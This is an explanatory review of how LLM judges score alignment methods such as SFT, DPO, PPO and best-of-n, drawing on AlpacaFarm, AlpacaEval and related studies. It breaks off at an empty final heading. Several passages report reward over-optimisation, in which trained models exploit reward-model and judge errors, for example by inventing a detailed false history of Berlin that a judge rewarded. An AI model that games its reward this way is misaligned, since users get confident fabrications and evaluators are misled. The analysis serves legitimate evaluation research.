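# Simple baselines that match elaborate alignment methods when a language model is the judge

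## How does an LLM judge score an alignment method?

A language model that has only been pre-trained predicts how a text continues, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further, using alignment methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one of the simpler methods, trains the model to reproduce example answers. Preference optimisation is more complex. It trains the model on judgements of which of two answers is better, either by reinforcement learning or through a loss function that uses the judgements directly. Researchers keep publishing new variants of preference optimisation, and they need evidence that each one beats the earlier ones.

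That evidence is hard to get, because most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer and human readers are expensive. For *AlpacaFarm*, a test bed for alignment methods, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowd-workers $242 to evaluate each model on 805 instructions. The usual substitute is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers or to grade a single answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provided the standard justification by showing that the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human verdicts more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

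Under this test, simple methods often score close to elaborate ones, and sometimes higher. The meaning of such a result depends on the steps between training the model and reporting its score.

### From base model to trained model

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, compared a range of preference methods in a pipeline built on public data, which makes it a good one to follow. One of their starting points is Mistral-7B, a base model (pre-trained only) with seven billion parameters. They first fine-tune it on UltraChat-200k, a public set of chat conversations. The SFT loss is

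$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the example answer to it, $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of such examples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over them. The answer has $|y|$ tokens (words or pieces of words); $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to that token. Training lowers the loss, which doesn't include bad answers, by raising the probability of each token in the example answer.

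In the classic pipeline for building preference pairs, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt and a human labeller picks the better one. Meng and colleagues instead use UltraFeedback, a ready-made set of pairs. In both cases, each item contains a prompt $x$, a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$.

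The older way to learn from pairs uses a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score $r(x,y)$. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training fits the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, then improves the language model in a loop. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training also penalises the language model more the further it drifts from the SFT model, because the reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike its training data.

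Best-of-n uses the same reward model but doesn't train the SFT model any further. Instead, the SFT model generates $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This requires more computation each time the model is used. AlpacaFarm's default was $n = 1{,}024$ answers per prompt.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective that PPO maximises, reward minus penalty, which has an exact solution on paper: the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards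 for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w^{k} - \Delta_l^{k})\big), \qquad \Delta_w = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)}, \quad \Delta_l = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

$K$ is the number of preference pairs and $k$ counts through them, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The log-ratios $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ measure how far training has raised or lowered the probability of the winning and the losing answer. (Papers usually write the frozen copy as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and call it the reference policy or even the reference model. It has nothing to do with the reference model of a benchmark, which comes up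 below.)

Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the bracket after $\sigma$ equals 0 and the loss for every pair is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If training then raises the log-ratio of the winning answer to +5 and lowers that of the losing answer to −5, the bracket equals 1 with $\beta = 0.1$, and the loss drops to 0.31. The pair's weight in the next update also shrinks, from 0.50 to 0.27, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly count for less. Variants of DPO change details like these. For instance, *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) adjusts $\beta$ during training to keep that weight from shrinking. SimPO removes the frozen copy and uses the average log-probability per token.

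### From answers to a win rate

The trained model now answers a fixed list of test prompts. A reference model, the same one for every model under test, has answered them as well. For each prompt the judge receives the question and both answers and returns a verdict. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which the judge prefers the tested model's answer to the reference model's:

$$\text{win rate}(m) = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i, z_i^{m}, z_i^{b})$$

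$N$ is the number of prompts, $z_i^m$ the tested model's answer to prompt $x_i$, and $z_i^b$ the reference model's. The verdict $f$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Some judges instead return a probability of winning, which goes into the average unchanged. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, point out two useful properties: a model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the two models turns a score of 30% into 70%.

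Meng and colleagues report that Mistral-7B's win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on 805 prompts was 6.2% after SFT and 12.5% after DPO, equivalent to winning on about 50 and 101 prompts, respectively.

An invented example with ten prompts shows the arithmetic. The figures are the judge's probabilities that the tested model's answer beats the reference model's.

| Prompt | SFT model | DPO model |
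|---|---|---|
| 1. Why do leaves change colour? | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 2. Write a limerick about a cat | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 3. Convert five miles to kilometres | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4. Plan three days in Rome | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 5. Fix this Python loop | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 6. Summarise this paragraph | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 7. Draft a resignation letter | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 8. Explain compound interest | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 9. Give me a recipe for dal | 0.35 | 0.60 |
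| 10. Compare two phone plans | 0.15 | 0.20 |

On prompt 3, both models produced the reference answer word for word, so each gets half a win. If the judge must choose one answer, the SFT model also wins prompts 1, 6, 7 and 8, for a win rate of 45%, and the DPO model also wins 1, 4, 7, 8 and 9, for 55%. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 42.5% for the SFT model and 49.5% for the DPO model.

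The ten-point gap comes from three prompts where the verdicts differ, and one of them, the Rome itinerary, was close. If the judge had decided that one the other way, both models would have scored 45%. With 805 prompts, a single verdict changes the win rate by only 0.12 points, but some verdicts are still close. The judge also compared the SFT and DPO answers only with the reference model's answers, not with each other, so the gap is one win rate subtracted from the other.

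### The benchmarks

Most of the comparisons in this literature run on a handful of prompt sets.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Reference model | Usual judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 805 | text-davinci-003 | 13 prompted annotators | Win rate |
| AlpacaEval 1 | 805 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Win rate |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw and length-controlled |
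| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80, two turns each | None | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | Mean grade, 1 to 10 |

The AlpacaFarm team took 805 instructions from five existing test sets: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. They chose the mixture to resemble what people typed into a public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. The instructions are fairly simple and all single-turn. The reference model was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and the judge was a pool of 13 "annotators", each a different combination of commercial model and prompt.

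AlpacaEval turned this set into a public leaderboard. Its first version kept text-davinci-003 as the reference model and made GPT-4 the only judge. According to the AlpacaEval documentation, the software shuffles the order of the two answers, since judges tend to favour whichever comes first, and then averages the verdicts. GPT-4 itself reached 95.3% on this version, which left little room for better models to score higher. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both reference model and judge, and scores answers by the judge's probability instead of a simple verdict. With these changes, Alpaca 7B's win rate fell from 26.5% to 2.6%, so a win rate means little without knowing the reference model and the judge. AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate the result if both answers were equally long.

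Arena-Hard has harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues started with 200,000 queries from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024). They sorted the queries into some 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo rate each query on seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. After discarding weak prompts and weak topics, they drew two prompts from each of 250 topics. Most of the resulting 500 prompts involve technical problem-solving. The judge writes its own solution first and then rates its preference on a five-point scale, so a heavy defeat counts more than a narrow one. It compares each pair of answers in both orders, which makes 1,000 judgements per model, and a Bradley–Terry fit converts these into a win rate.

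For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues wrote ten questions in each of eight categories, such as writing, maths, coding and roleplay, and gave each question a follow-up (for example, "Rewrite your previous response. Start every sentence with the letter A."). They also tried pairwise judging, but papers on alignment methods mostly use single-answer grading, in which the judge gives each answer a mark from 1 to 10 without comparing it to a reference model's answer. Zheng and colleagues warned that this format may miss subtle differences between two models and that marks may shift when the judge changes. For example, Meng and colleagues' Mistral SFT model averages 6.3 with GPT-4 as judge and 4.8 with GPT-4 Turbo.

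The benchmarks' designers checked them against human votes. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2, for example, ranks 38 models in nearly the same order as Chatbot Arena visitors do, with a rank correlation of 0.98. This is good evidence that the benchmark can distinguish a weak chatbot from a strong one, but much weaker evidence that it can distinguish two models that started from the same SFT model and differ only in the last training step, which is the comparison needed in papers on alignment methods.

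All of this dates from 2023 and 2024, and the field still uses it. Ayyagari's *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) studies judge reliability on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench because they are so common in published work on post-training. Two preference-optimisation papers from August and September 2026, *Se-DPO* (2026) and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), report results on all three. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports results on MT-Bench and both versions of AlpacaEval, but to save on judging costs it uses only the first 200 of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts by ID, rather than a random sample.

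A benchmark's judge model can become unavailable while its prompts are still usable. OpenAI shut off gpt-4-1106-preview on 26 March 2026, according to a developer's post in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the company's forum. This version of GPT-4 Turbo was the standard judge for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, so nobody can now rerun the original protocol through OpenAI's public service. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps one set of AlpacaEval 2 scores from the old judge and takes its other scores from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. Qu and colleagues left Arena-Hard out of their main results after they tried GPT-4.1 as a replacement judge and got a ranking of methods quite different from the published one. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4.1 as well, on 14 January 2027.

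### What a near-tie can mean

Qu and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B include a typical cluster of similar scores. On AlpacaEval 2, plain DPO has a length-controlled win rate of 19.2%, and three later refinements of it, R-DPO, ε-DPO and SimPO, have 19.5%, 19.6% and 19.7%. With 805 prompts, a half-point difference is hard to distinguish from chance. Two methods are in a near-tie when the benchmark can't distinguish the gap between them from zero, and a near-tie can be interpreted in three ways.

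The simple baseline and the elaborate method may be equally good. If so, the elaborate method's extra steps have no benefit on these prompts, and the two should also score about the same on other measures, such as human votes or tests with checkable answers.

Alternatively, one method may be better and the judge cannot detect the difference. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the same questions twice and asked GPT-4 to compare each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. So when two answers are close in quality, their order often decides the verdict, and shuffling makes those verdicts random, which shrinks the measured gap between methods. The fixed reference model can also hide a difference. A model with seven billion parameters loses to GPT-4 Turbo on most prompts, and an answer that improves but still loses adds little or nothing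 to the win rate. If this explanation is right, a more accurate judge or a direct comparison of the two methods' answers should reveal the gap.

The judge may also reward a trait that both methods supply, such as length and neat formatting. SFT on long, neat examples teaches that style, and so does training on preference pairs in which the longer, neater answer usually won. Both methods then score higher, and the tie doesn't show which model is more often right. AlpacaEval's documentation cautions that judges like GPT-4 may favour longer outputs and the outputs of models fine-tuned on GPT-4's own. The risk is greater when one strong model writes the training answers, labels the training preferences and judges the final test. A model trained on its answers and a model trained on its preferences can then end up with the same habits, which it scores highly. In AlpacaFarm's simulated experiments,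 the same 13 annotators labelled the training pairs, with some random errors added, and judged the finished models. If a shared trait explains a near-tie, both scores should fall once that trait stops counting, and any difference in substance could then show.

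## What did AlpacaFarm find when it compared simple and elaborate methods?

Human raters can help show whether a higher win rate reflects better answers or only habits that an LLM judge rewards. AlpacaFarm compared simple and elaborate methods using only LLM annotators, then repeated much of the comparison with human labels and human raters. The human raters also judged a model that had learned only from the LLM annotators, and this test is the most useful one for interpreting win rates.

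### One experiment, run twice

Every preference method in the study starts from the same model, SFT 10k. Dubois and colleagues made it by fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, on 10,000 instructions with answers written by text-davinci-003. SFT 10k then wrote two answers to each of 10,000 new instructions, and annotators picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers kept another 20,000 instructions, without answers, for methods that generate their own training text.

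In the human version, the annotators were crowd-workers. The researchers tested 34 candidates on 25 questions and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' verdicts more than 70% of the time. Labelling the 10,000 pairs cost about $3,000.

The simulated version replaces the crowd-workers with 13 prompted annotators, of which five run on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on text-davinci-003. Their prompts differ in layout and in the number of worked examples. One GPT-4 prompt includes an instruction to prefer long answers, and another includes an instruction to prefer short ones. All 13 sample their verdicts with some randomness, so the same annotator can give different verdicts on the same pair.

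The simulation also flips 25% of the training labels. It labels half of the pairs by coin toss, and half of the tosses contradict the verdict an annotator would have given. The final test uses the same 13 annotators without the coin tosses.

The simulated annotators include noise because human annotators are noisy too. Dubois and colleagues measured how often a single verdict differs from the majority of three others. The rate was 35% for humans, 26% for the simulated pool without the random flips, 43% for the pool with them, and 10% for a single GPT-4 prompt with no randomness.

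The pool agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 65% of pairs, and a further human agreed with that majority on 66%. By this measure the pool is about as good as a person, but both scores are only about 15 points above the 50% expected from guessing. One GPT-4 prompt reached 68%, but the researchers chose not to rely on it alone because its judgments were too consistent to vary as a crowd's do.

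### The scores

Besides SFT, PPO and best-of-n, the study covers several methods that reuse ordinary fine-tuning. Binary FeedME fine-tunes SFT 10k on the winning answer in each pair and ignores the losing one. Binary reward conditioning trains on both answers, each preceded by a "good" or "bad" marker, and supplies the "good" marker at test time. Expert iteration collects best-of-n answers to new instructions and fine-tunes the model on them, so that it learns to produce such answers in one attempt. Quark repeatedly sorts the model's own answers by reward and trains on the top group, with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. Dubois and colleagues added DPO in a later version of the paper, but only in simulation.

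All win rates are against text-davinci-003, and the ± figures are standard errors.

| Model or method | Type | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI model | 79.0 ± 1.4 | 69.8 ± 1.6 |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI model | 61.4 ± 1.7 | 52.9 ± 1.7 |
| PPO | Reinforcement learning | 46.8 ± 1.8 | 55.1 ± 1.7 |
| DPO | Direct loss on preference pairs | 46.8 ± 1.7 | – |
| Best-of-1024 | Sampling, no extra training | 45.0 ± 1.7 | 50.7 ± 1.8 |
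| Expert iteration | Fine-tuning on best-of-n answers | 41.9 ± 1.7 | 45.7 ± 1.7 |
| SFT on 52k examples | Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.2 ± 1.7 | 40.7 ± 1.7 |
| SFT on 10k examples | Fine-tuning on example answers | 36.7 ± 1.7 | 44.3 ± 1.7 |
| Binary FeedME | Fine-tuning on winning answers | 36.6 ± 1.7 | 37.9 ± 1.7 |
| Quark | Fine-tuning on top-reward answers | 35.6 ± 1.7 | – |
| Binary reward conditioning | Fine-tuning on marked answers | 32.4 ± 1.6 | – |
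| text-davinci-001 | OpenAI model | 24.4 ± 1.5 | 32.5 ± 1.6 |
| LLaMA 7B | Base model, no fine-tuning | 11.3 ± 1.1 | 6.5 ± 0.9 |

For the preference methods, the two win-rate columns describe different models. The PPO model in the simulated column was trained on simulated preferences and evaluated by the simulated judge, while the one in the human column was trained on human preferences and evaluated by human raters. SFT uses no preferences, so both columns show results for the same model under different judges, as they do for the untrained LLaMA and the three OpenAI models.

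SFT accounted for between 70% and 80% of the improvement from the base model to the best method, and it took less than an hour of training on one eight-GPU machine. In simulation, SFT raised LLaMA's win rate by 25 points, and PPO added another 10. With humans, SFT added 38 points and PPO 11. Running SFT on five times as many examples didn't clearly help. The win rate rose by 2.5 points in simulation and fell by 3.6 with humans, and the standard errors are large enough that both changes could be chance.

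Best-of-n also did well for such a simple method. In simulation it nearly tied with PPO, finishing 1.8 points behind. With human judges the gap was 4.4 points, which is suggestive but could be due to chance. Best-of-n also didn't need 1,024 samples, since Dubois and colleagues report a human win rate of 51% with 16. But even 16 samples multiply the compute needed for every answer, whereas PPO needs under two hours of training once. Expert iteration is meant to avoid that extra compute by training the model on the answers best-of-n selects, but it scored 3 points below best-of-n in simulation and 5 points below with human judges.

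The clearest near-tie is between SFT 10k and Binary FeedME, at 36.7% and 36.6% in the simulated column. From those scores alone, the extra training on winning answers appears to make no difference. In the human column, FeedME is 6.4 points worse. The simulated judge may have missed a real difference. But humans rated a different FeedME model, one trained on human-preferred answers, and that training may have produced a worse model. To separate the two explanations, human raters would have to judge the simulation-trained FeedME model as well. Dubois and colleagues ran that kind of test only for PPO.

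### Human raters judge the simulated winner

The researchers gave the human raters answers from two PPO models, the best one from the simulation and one trained on the labels of the single, consistent GPT-4 prompt.

| PPO trained on preferences from | Judge | PPO (%) | SFT 10k (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 annotators, 25% flips | 13 annotators | 46.8 | 36.7 | +10.1 |
| 13 annotators, 25% flips | Humans | 43 | 44 | −1 |
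| One GPT-4 prompt | Humans | 50 | 44 | +6 |
| Humans | Humans | 55.1 | 44.3 | +10.8 |

PPO improved on SFT by ten points according to the simulated judge, but not at all according to human raters. PPO's training data is the same in both rows, so this disagreement can't come from different training sets, which complicate the FeedME comparison.

The flipped labels explain part of the poor human score. A reward model trained on them learns less, and PPO trained on cleaner GPT-4 labels scored seven points higher with human raters. But a poor reward model should lower PPO's score under both judges, so the flipped labels don't explain why there was a large gain under one judge and none under the other.

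The more likely explanation is that PPO learned preferences that the 13 simulated annotators share with each other but not with people. Randomly flipping labels doesn't hide these preferences, because the flips largely cancel out over thousands of pairs. As evidence that such preferences exist, Dubois and colleagues found that the majority vote of four simulated verdicts differed from the majority vote of four human ones on about 38% of pairs. Some of that disagreement comes from human inconsistency, but voting should have removed much of that inconsistency.

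PPO made answers more than twice as long, but length alone doesn't explain the gap, because humans favoured the longer answer about as often as the simulated annotators did (62% and 64% of the time). The content of the extra text may matter more. When asked "Who made Berlin?", SFT 10k replied that the German people did. The simulation-trained PPO model wrote a full history, in which tribes called the Tubal and Jabal arrived around 2300 BC and the Romans later renamed the city "Berlinium". A judge that rewards detail without checking it would prefer the second answer. This is one example, and the PPO model trained on human preferences also invented things, such as Bismarck being mayor of Berlin. In their summary of the project, Dubois and colleagues wrote that they did not know how much of the improvement in win rates came from style and how much from factual accuracy.

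Simple baselines often look weak because elaborate methods achieve higher win rates with an LLM judge. In this AlpacaFarm comparison, the elaborate method's whole advantage disappeared when people did the judging. PPO still helped when it was trained on human preferences, where human raters gave it a win rate almost 11 points higher than SFT's.

### Why a consistent judge missed over-optimisation

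A reward model only approximates the preferences it learned from. As a method keeps raising the reward, answer quality improves at first, but eventually the answers score well only because of the reward model's mistakes, and quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Best-of-n shows the mechanism most simply. With 16 candidates, the highest-scoring answer is usually a good one. With 1,024, there are many more chances that some answer gets a high score by mistake, and best-of-n will select exactly that answer. A standard measure of how hard best-of-n pushes is

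$$\text{KL}(n) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the distance between the distribution of selected answers and that of the SFT model's ordinary answers. It is 1.8 for $n=16$ and 5.9 for $n=1{,}024$.

Dubois and colleagues tested for over-optimisation in three settings, each with its own source of preferences and its own judge. They increased the number of samples in best-of-n and expert iteration and the number of training steps in PPO. With human labels and human raters, win rates rose and then fell. PPO peaked after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps, and best-of-n at around 16 samples. The 13 annotators with flipped labels produced the same rise and fall. When a single GPT-4 prompt was both labeller and judge, win rates kept rising. In that setting best-of-1024 scored well above PPO, although human raters ranked PPO first.

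GPT-4's consistency explains much of this. The GPT-4 prompt gives the same verdict on the same pair every time, so its preferences are easy for a reward model to learn, which leaves fewer mistakes for best-of-n to exploit. The test also uses the same prompt. If GPT-4 favors something that people don't, the reward model learns to score it highly, best-of-n selects for it, and GPT-4 then counts the result as a win. Optimizing harder against the reward model therefore looks harmless, because the test can't detect where GPT-4's preferences differ from people's.

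So the consistent judge reversed the order of a simple and an elaborate method, and made the simple one look much better than it was. This matters for later results in which best-of-n or a similar baseline beats a trained model, because AlpacaEval and most other benchmarks use one judge model with a fixed prompt, which is closer to the single GPT-4 prompt than to the noisy pool.

To narrow down the cause of over-optimisation, the researchers trained reward models on labels from the pool and from the single GPT-4 prompt, each with and without 25% of the labels flipped at random. Win rates kept rising with more samples when no labels were flipped, even for the pool, but over-optimisation appeared for both sources when they were. The variety of the pool's 13 annotators therefore mattered much less than the random errors. The researchers had tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and picked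 25% because it was the lowest that produced over-optimisation. The simulation's resemblance to human data on this point is therefore partly a result of tuning, which makes it weaker evidence than an untuned match would be.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found over-optimisation with clean labels as well as with 25% of labels flipped. They treated the scores of AlpacaFarm's seven-billion-parameter reward model, which had learned from human preferences, as the truth, and trained much smaller reward models to imitate it. The over-optimisation with clean labels presumably arose because a small model can't copy a large one exactly. To fix this, they trained five reward models that differed only in their random starting point, and gave each answer the lowest of the five scores, so that an answer needed a high score from all five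 to win. For best-of-n, this eliminated the decline and improved final scores by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. The strength of best-of-n as a baseline therefore depends a lot on its reward model and on a sensible choice of $n$.

### What the rank correlation of 0.98 covers

AlpacaFarm's main result is a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the simulated and human rankings, where 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order. This seems inconsistent with a PPO model that gained ten points in simulation but none when people judged it.

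Part of the answer is that the correlation doesn't include that result. It pairs the simulated score of the simulation-trained PPO model with the human score of the *human-trained* PPO model. It therefore suggests that if a method does well in the simulation, it will probably do well once someone retrains it on human preferences. The correlation doesn't measure whether people like the models that come out of the simulation, and Dubois and colleagues described that transfer to human raters as brittle.

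The rest of the answer lies in how the correlation works. For $n$ systems without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between system $i$'s positions in the two rankings. Ten systems in the table of scores have both a simulated and a human win rate. Their two rankings differ by two swaps of neighbours: PPO with ChatGPT, and SFT 10k with SFT 52k. Four systems each move by one place, so the sum is 4 and $\rho$ is $1 - 24/990$, or 0.98.

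Most of these comparisons are easy, since the simulated win rates range from 11% to 79% and 38 of the 45 pairs are more than five points apart. If the human raters had reversed the order of PPO, best-of-1024 and expert iteration, and also the order of SFT 52k, SFT 10k and Binary FeedME, but matched the simulation otherwise, the simulation would have been wrong about nearly every close comparison. The correlation across all the systems would still have been 0.90, while the correlation across those six would have been 0.54.

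The actual rank correlation for those six systems is 0.94, with only the two SFT models swapped. That's a good result, but six is a small sample, and rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps. SFT 10k ranks above Binary FeedME in both columns, which counts as agreement even though the gap is 0.1 points in one and 6.4 in the other. The swap between PPO and ChatGPT is less concerning because the researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, which probably lost it votes.

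Evaluators of search engines have the same problem. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that adding systems of very different strengths can raise a rank correlation even if the judge can't separate the best ones. In *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024), removing the 15 weakest of 75 search systems lowered the correlation between LLM-based and human rankings from 0.89 to 0.84. (These figures use Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.)

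The effect is larger for chatbots that people rate almost equally. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rank 18 chatbots and compared the results with Chatbot Arena's human ratings. When they compared only pairs with similar ratings, leaving out any too close for the human votes to separate, agreement fell sharply for almost every judge. With GPT-4o judging answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, Kendall's tau dropped by 25 points for pairs within about 40 rating points of each other, so roughly one more pair in eight was in the wrong order. Newer judges also vary widely. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), agreement with the human ranking of nine systems ranged from 0.167 to 0.889 depending on the judge.

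A 40-point gap on Chatbot Arena's scale means that people prefer the stronger model about 56% of the time. By the same formula, the human win rates of PPO and best-of-1024 in AlpacaFarm correspond to a gap of about 31 points. This is the study's main comparison between an elaborate method and a simple one, and it falls in the range where LLM judges are least reliable.

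## Does preference optimisation add anything to good supervised fine-tuning?

In AlpacaFarm, human raters gave a PPO model trained on human preferences a win rate almost 11 points above SFT's. A gain like that can have several sources. The preferences may come from a better judge of answers than the writer of the SFT examples, in which case SFT would catch up if someone better wrote its examples. The researchers may have tuned the preference method more carefully than the baseline. Or learning from comparisons may teach a model something that imitation can't. Only the last is a reason to prefer the elaborate method, and many experiments vary more than one of these factors at once.

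### A stronger teacher for the baseline

In early 2024, open recipes for chat models usually relied on two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 had written much of the text in the public SFT datasets, while the stronger GPT-4 had labelled the newer preference datasets. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked how much of the gain from preference optimisation came from this difference in strength.

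Sharma and colleagues took about 46,000 single-turn instructions from ShareGPT, a public dataset of chatbot conversations with answers by GPT-3.5. They also had GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude answer the same instructions, which gave them three possible teachers. The full pipeline used 10% of the prompts for SFT and the rest for AI feedback. For each feedback prompt, a critic (GPT-4 or Claude) chose between an answer from the teacher and one from the SFT model, and the SFT model was then trained on these choices with DPO. Most pipelines draw both answers from the SFT model, but Sharma and colleagues found that including the teacher's answer produced better models. The simple baseline was SFT on all the prompts. Using only 10% of the prompts for SFT probably didn't hurt the pipeline much, since Llama 7B scored nearly as well after SFT on 10% of the prompts as on all of them.

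The final test used the prompts and reference model of the first AlpacaEval. The critic was also the evaluator, with the same prompt wording in both roles. That should favour the feedback pipeline, which trains directly on the evaluator's judgements.

With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, feedback raised win rates substantially for almost every base model, in some cases by more than ten points. But for every base model tested, from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families, SFT on answers from GPT-4, a better teacher, matched or beat the pipeline that combined GPT-3.5's answers with GPT-4's feedback. The same thing happened when Claude replaced GPT-4 as teacher, critic and evaluator.

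The size of the effect depended heavily on the base model. After GPT-3.5 SFT and DPO on GPT-4's feedback, Mistral 7B reached 71.1% and Llama 7B only 45.0%, which was little better than SFT alone. Weak preference data from Llama could have caused the gap, so the researchers swapped the two models' datasets. Llama rose to 47.6% with Mistral's pairs and Mistral fell to 68.5% with Llama's, so the source of the pairs mattered far less than the base model.

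Sharma and colleagues also tried PPO on Mistral. DPO had added 14.4 points to the SFT model's score, while the best of five PPO runs added 3.4 and finished about 20 points behind the model fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers. They attribute PPO's weak result partly to a small computing budget, so it is weak evidence of how PPO would perform with more compute. But switching to GPT-4 as the teacher improved Mistral more than either preference method did.

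In the last step, the better teacher, GPT-4, wrote the SFT answers for the full pipeline and labelled the pairs. DPO then brought little or no improvement over plain SFT on GPT-4's answers.

### Why imitation can beat feedback

Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with a toy problem. A model chooses among 100 actions, ranked from worst to best by their true reward. A strong teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile and a weak student's on the 40th. SFT learns from 500,000 of the teacher's choices. The feedback method draws 500,000 pairs of actions from the student, labels them using the true reward, and fits a reward model. It then computes the best policy exactly, using the solution that DPO starts from. The feedback policy improved on the student, but SFT still achieved a higher average reward.

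That solution only multiplies probabilities that the student already has. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in the toy problem, one extra unit of reward multiplies an action's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If an action earns one unit more than the student's most likely action but starts out 50 million times rarer, it will still be about 2,300 times rarer after training. The student also rarely or never draws such actions for the pairs, so the reward model has no evidence that they are good. A lower $\beta$ would push harder towards high rewards, but also towards the reward model's mistakes. If the student sometimes produced actions above the 80th percentile, feedback could make it better than the teacher.

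This explanation suits the pipeline with GPT-3.5 as teacher, where the pairs contained no answers by GPT-4, but not the pipeline with GPT-4 in every role, where each pair contained one. A simpler explanation for that pipeline is that GPT-4 probably preferred its own answer in most pairs, so the preference labels mainly taught the model to write like GPT-4, which SFT on GPT-4's answers already teaches.

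The evidence for a better teacher has a weakness, because in the main comparisons GPT-4 both wrote the baseline's training answers and judged the results. GPT-4's answers may be better training data than GPT-3.5's, or the baseline may have picked up habits that GPT-4 favours as a judge. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude doesn't separate these explanations, because Claude then judged models trained on its own answers. Having Claude judge the models trained on GPT-4's answers would be a useful test. The feedback pipeline was also exposed to GPT-4's preferences, but a verdict only identifies the better of two texts, whereas a full answer provides up to a few hundred tokens to copy.

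Sharma and colleagues also warn against applying their result to human feedback. People paid to write answers at scale may not write detailed or well-informed ones, even though they prefer such answers when they see them. Human preferences can therefore contain information that human demonstrations lack. People also find comparing two answers easier than writing one, which is another reason to collect their preferences. For a language model, labelling a pair can take more computation than writing an answer, because the critic has to read both candidates.

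### The same answers, with and without comparisons

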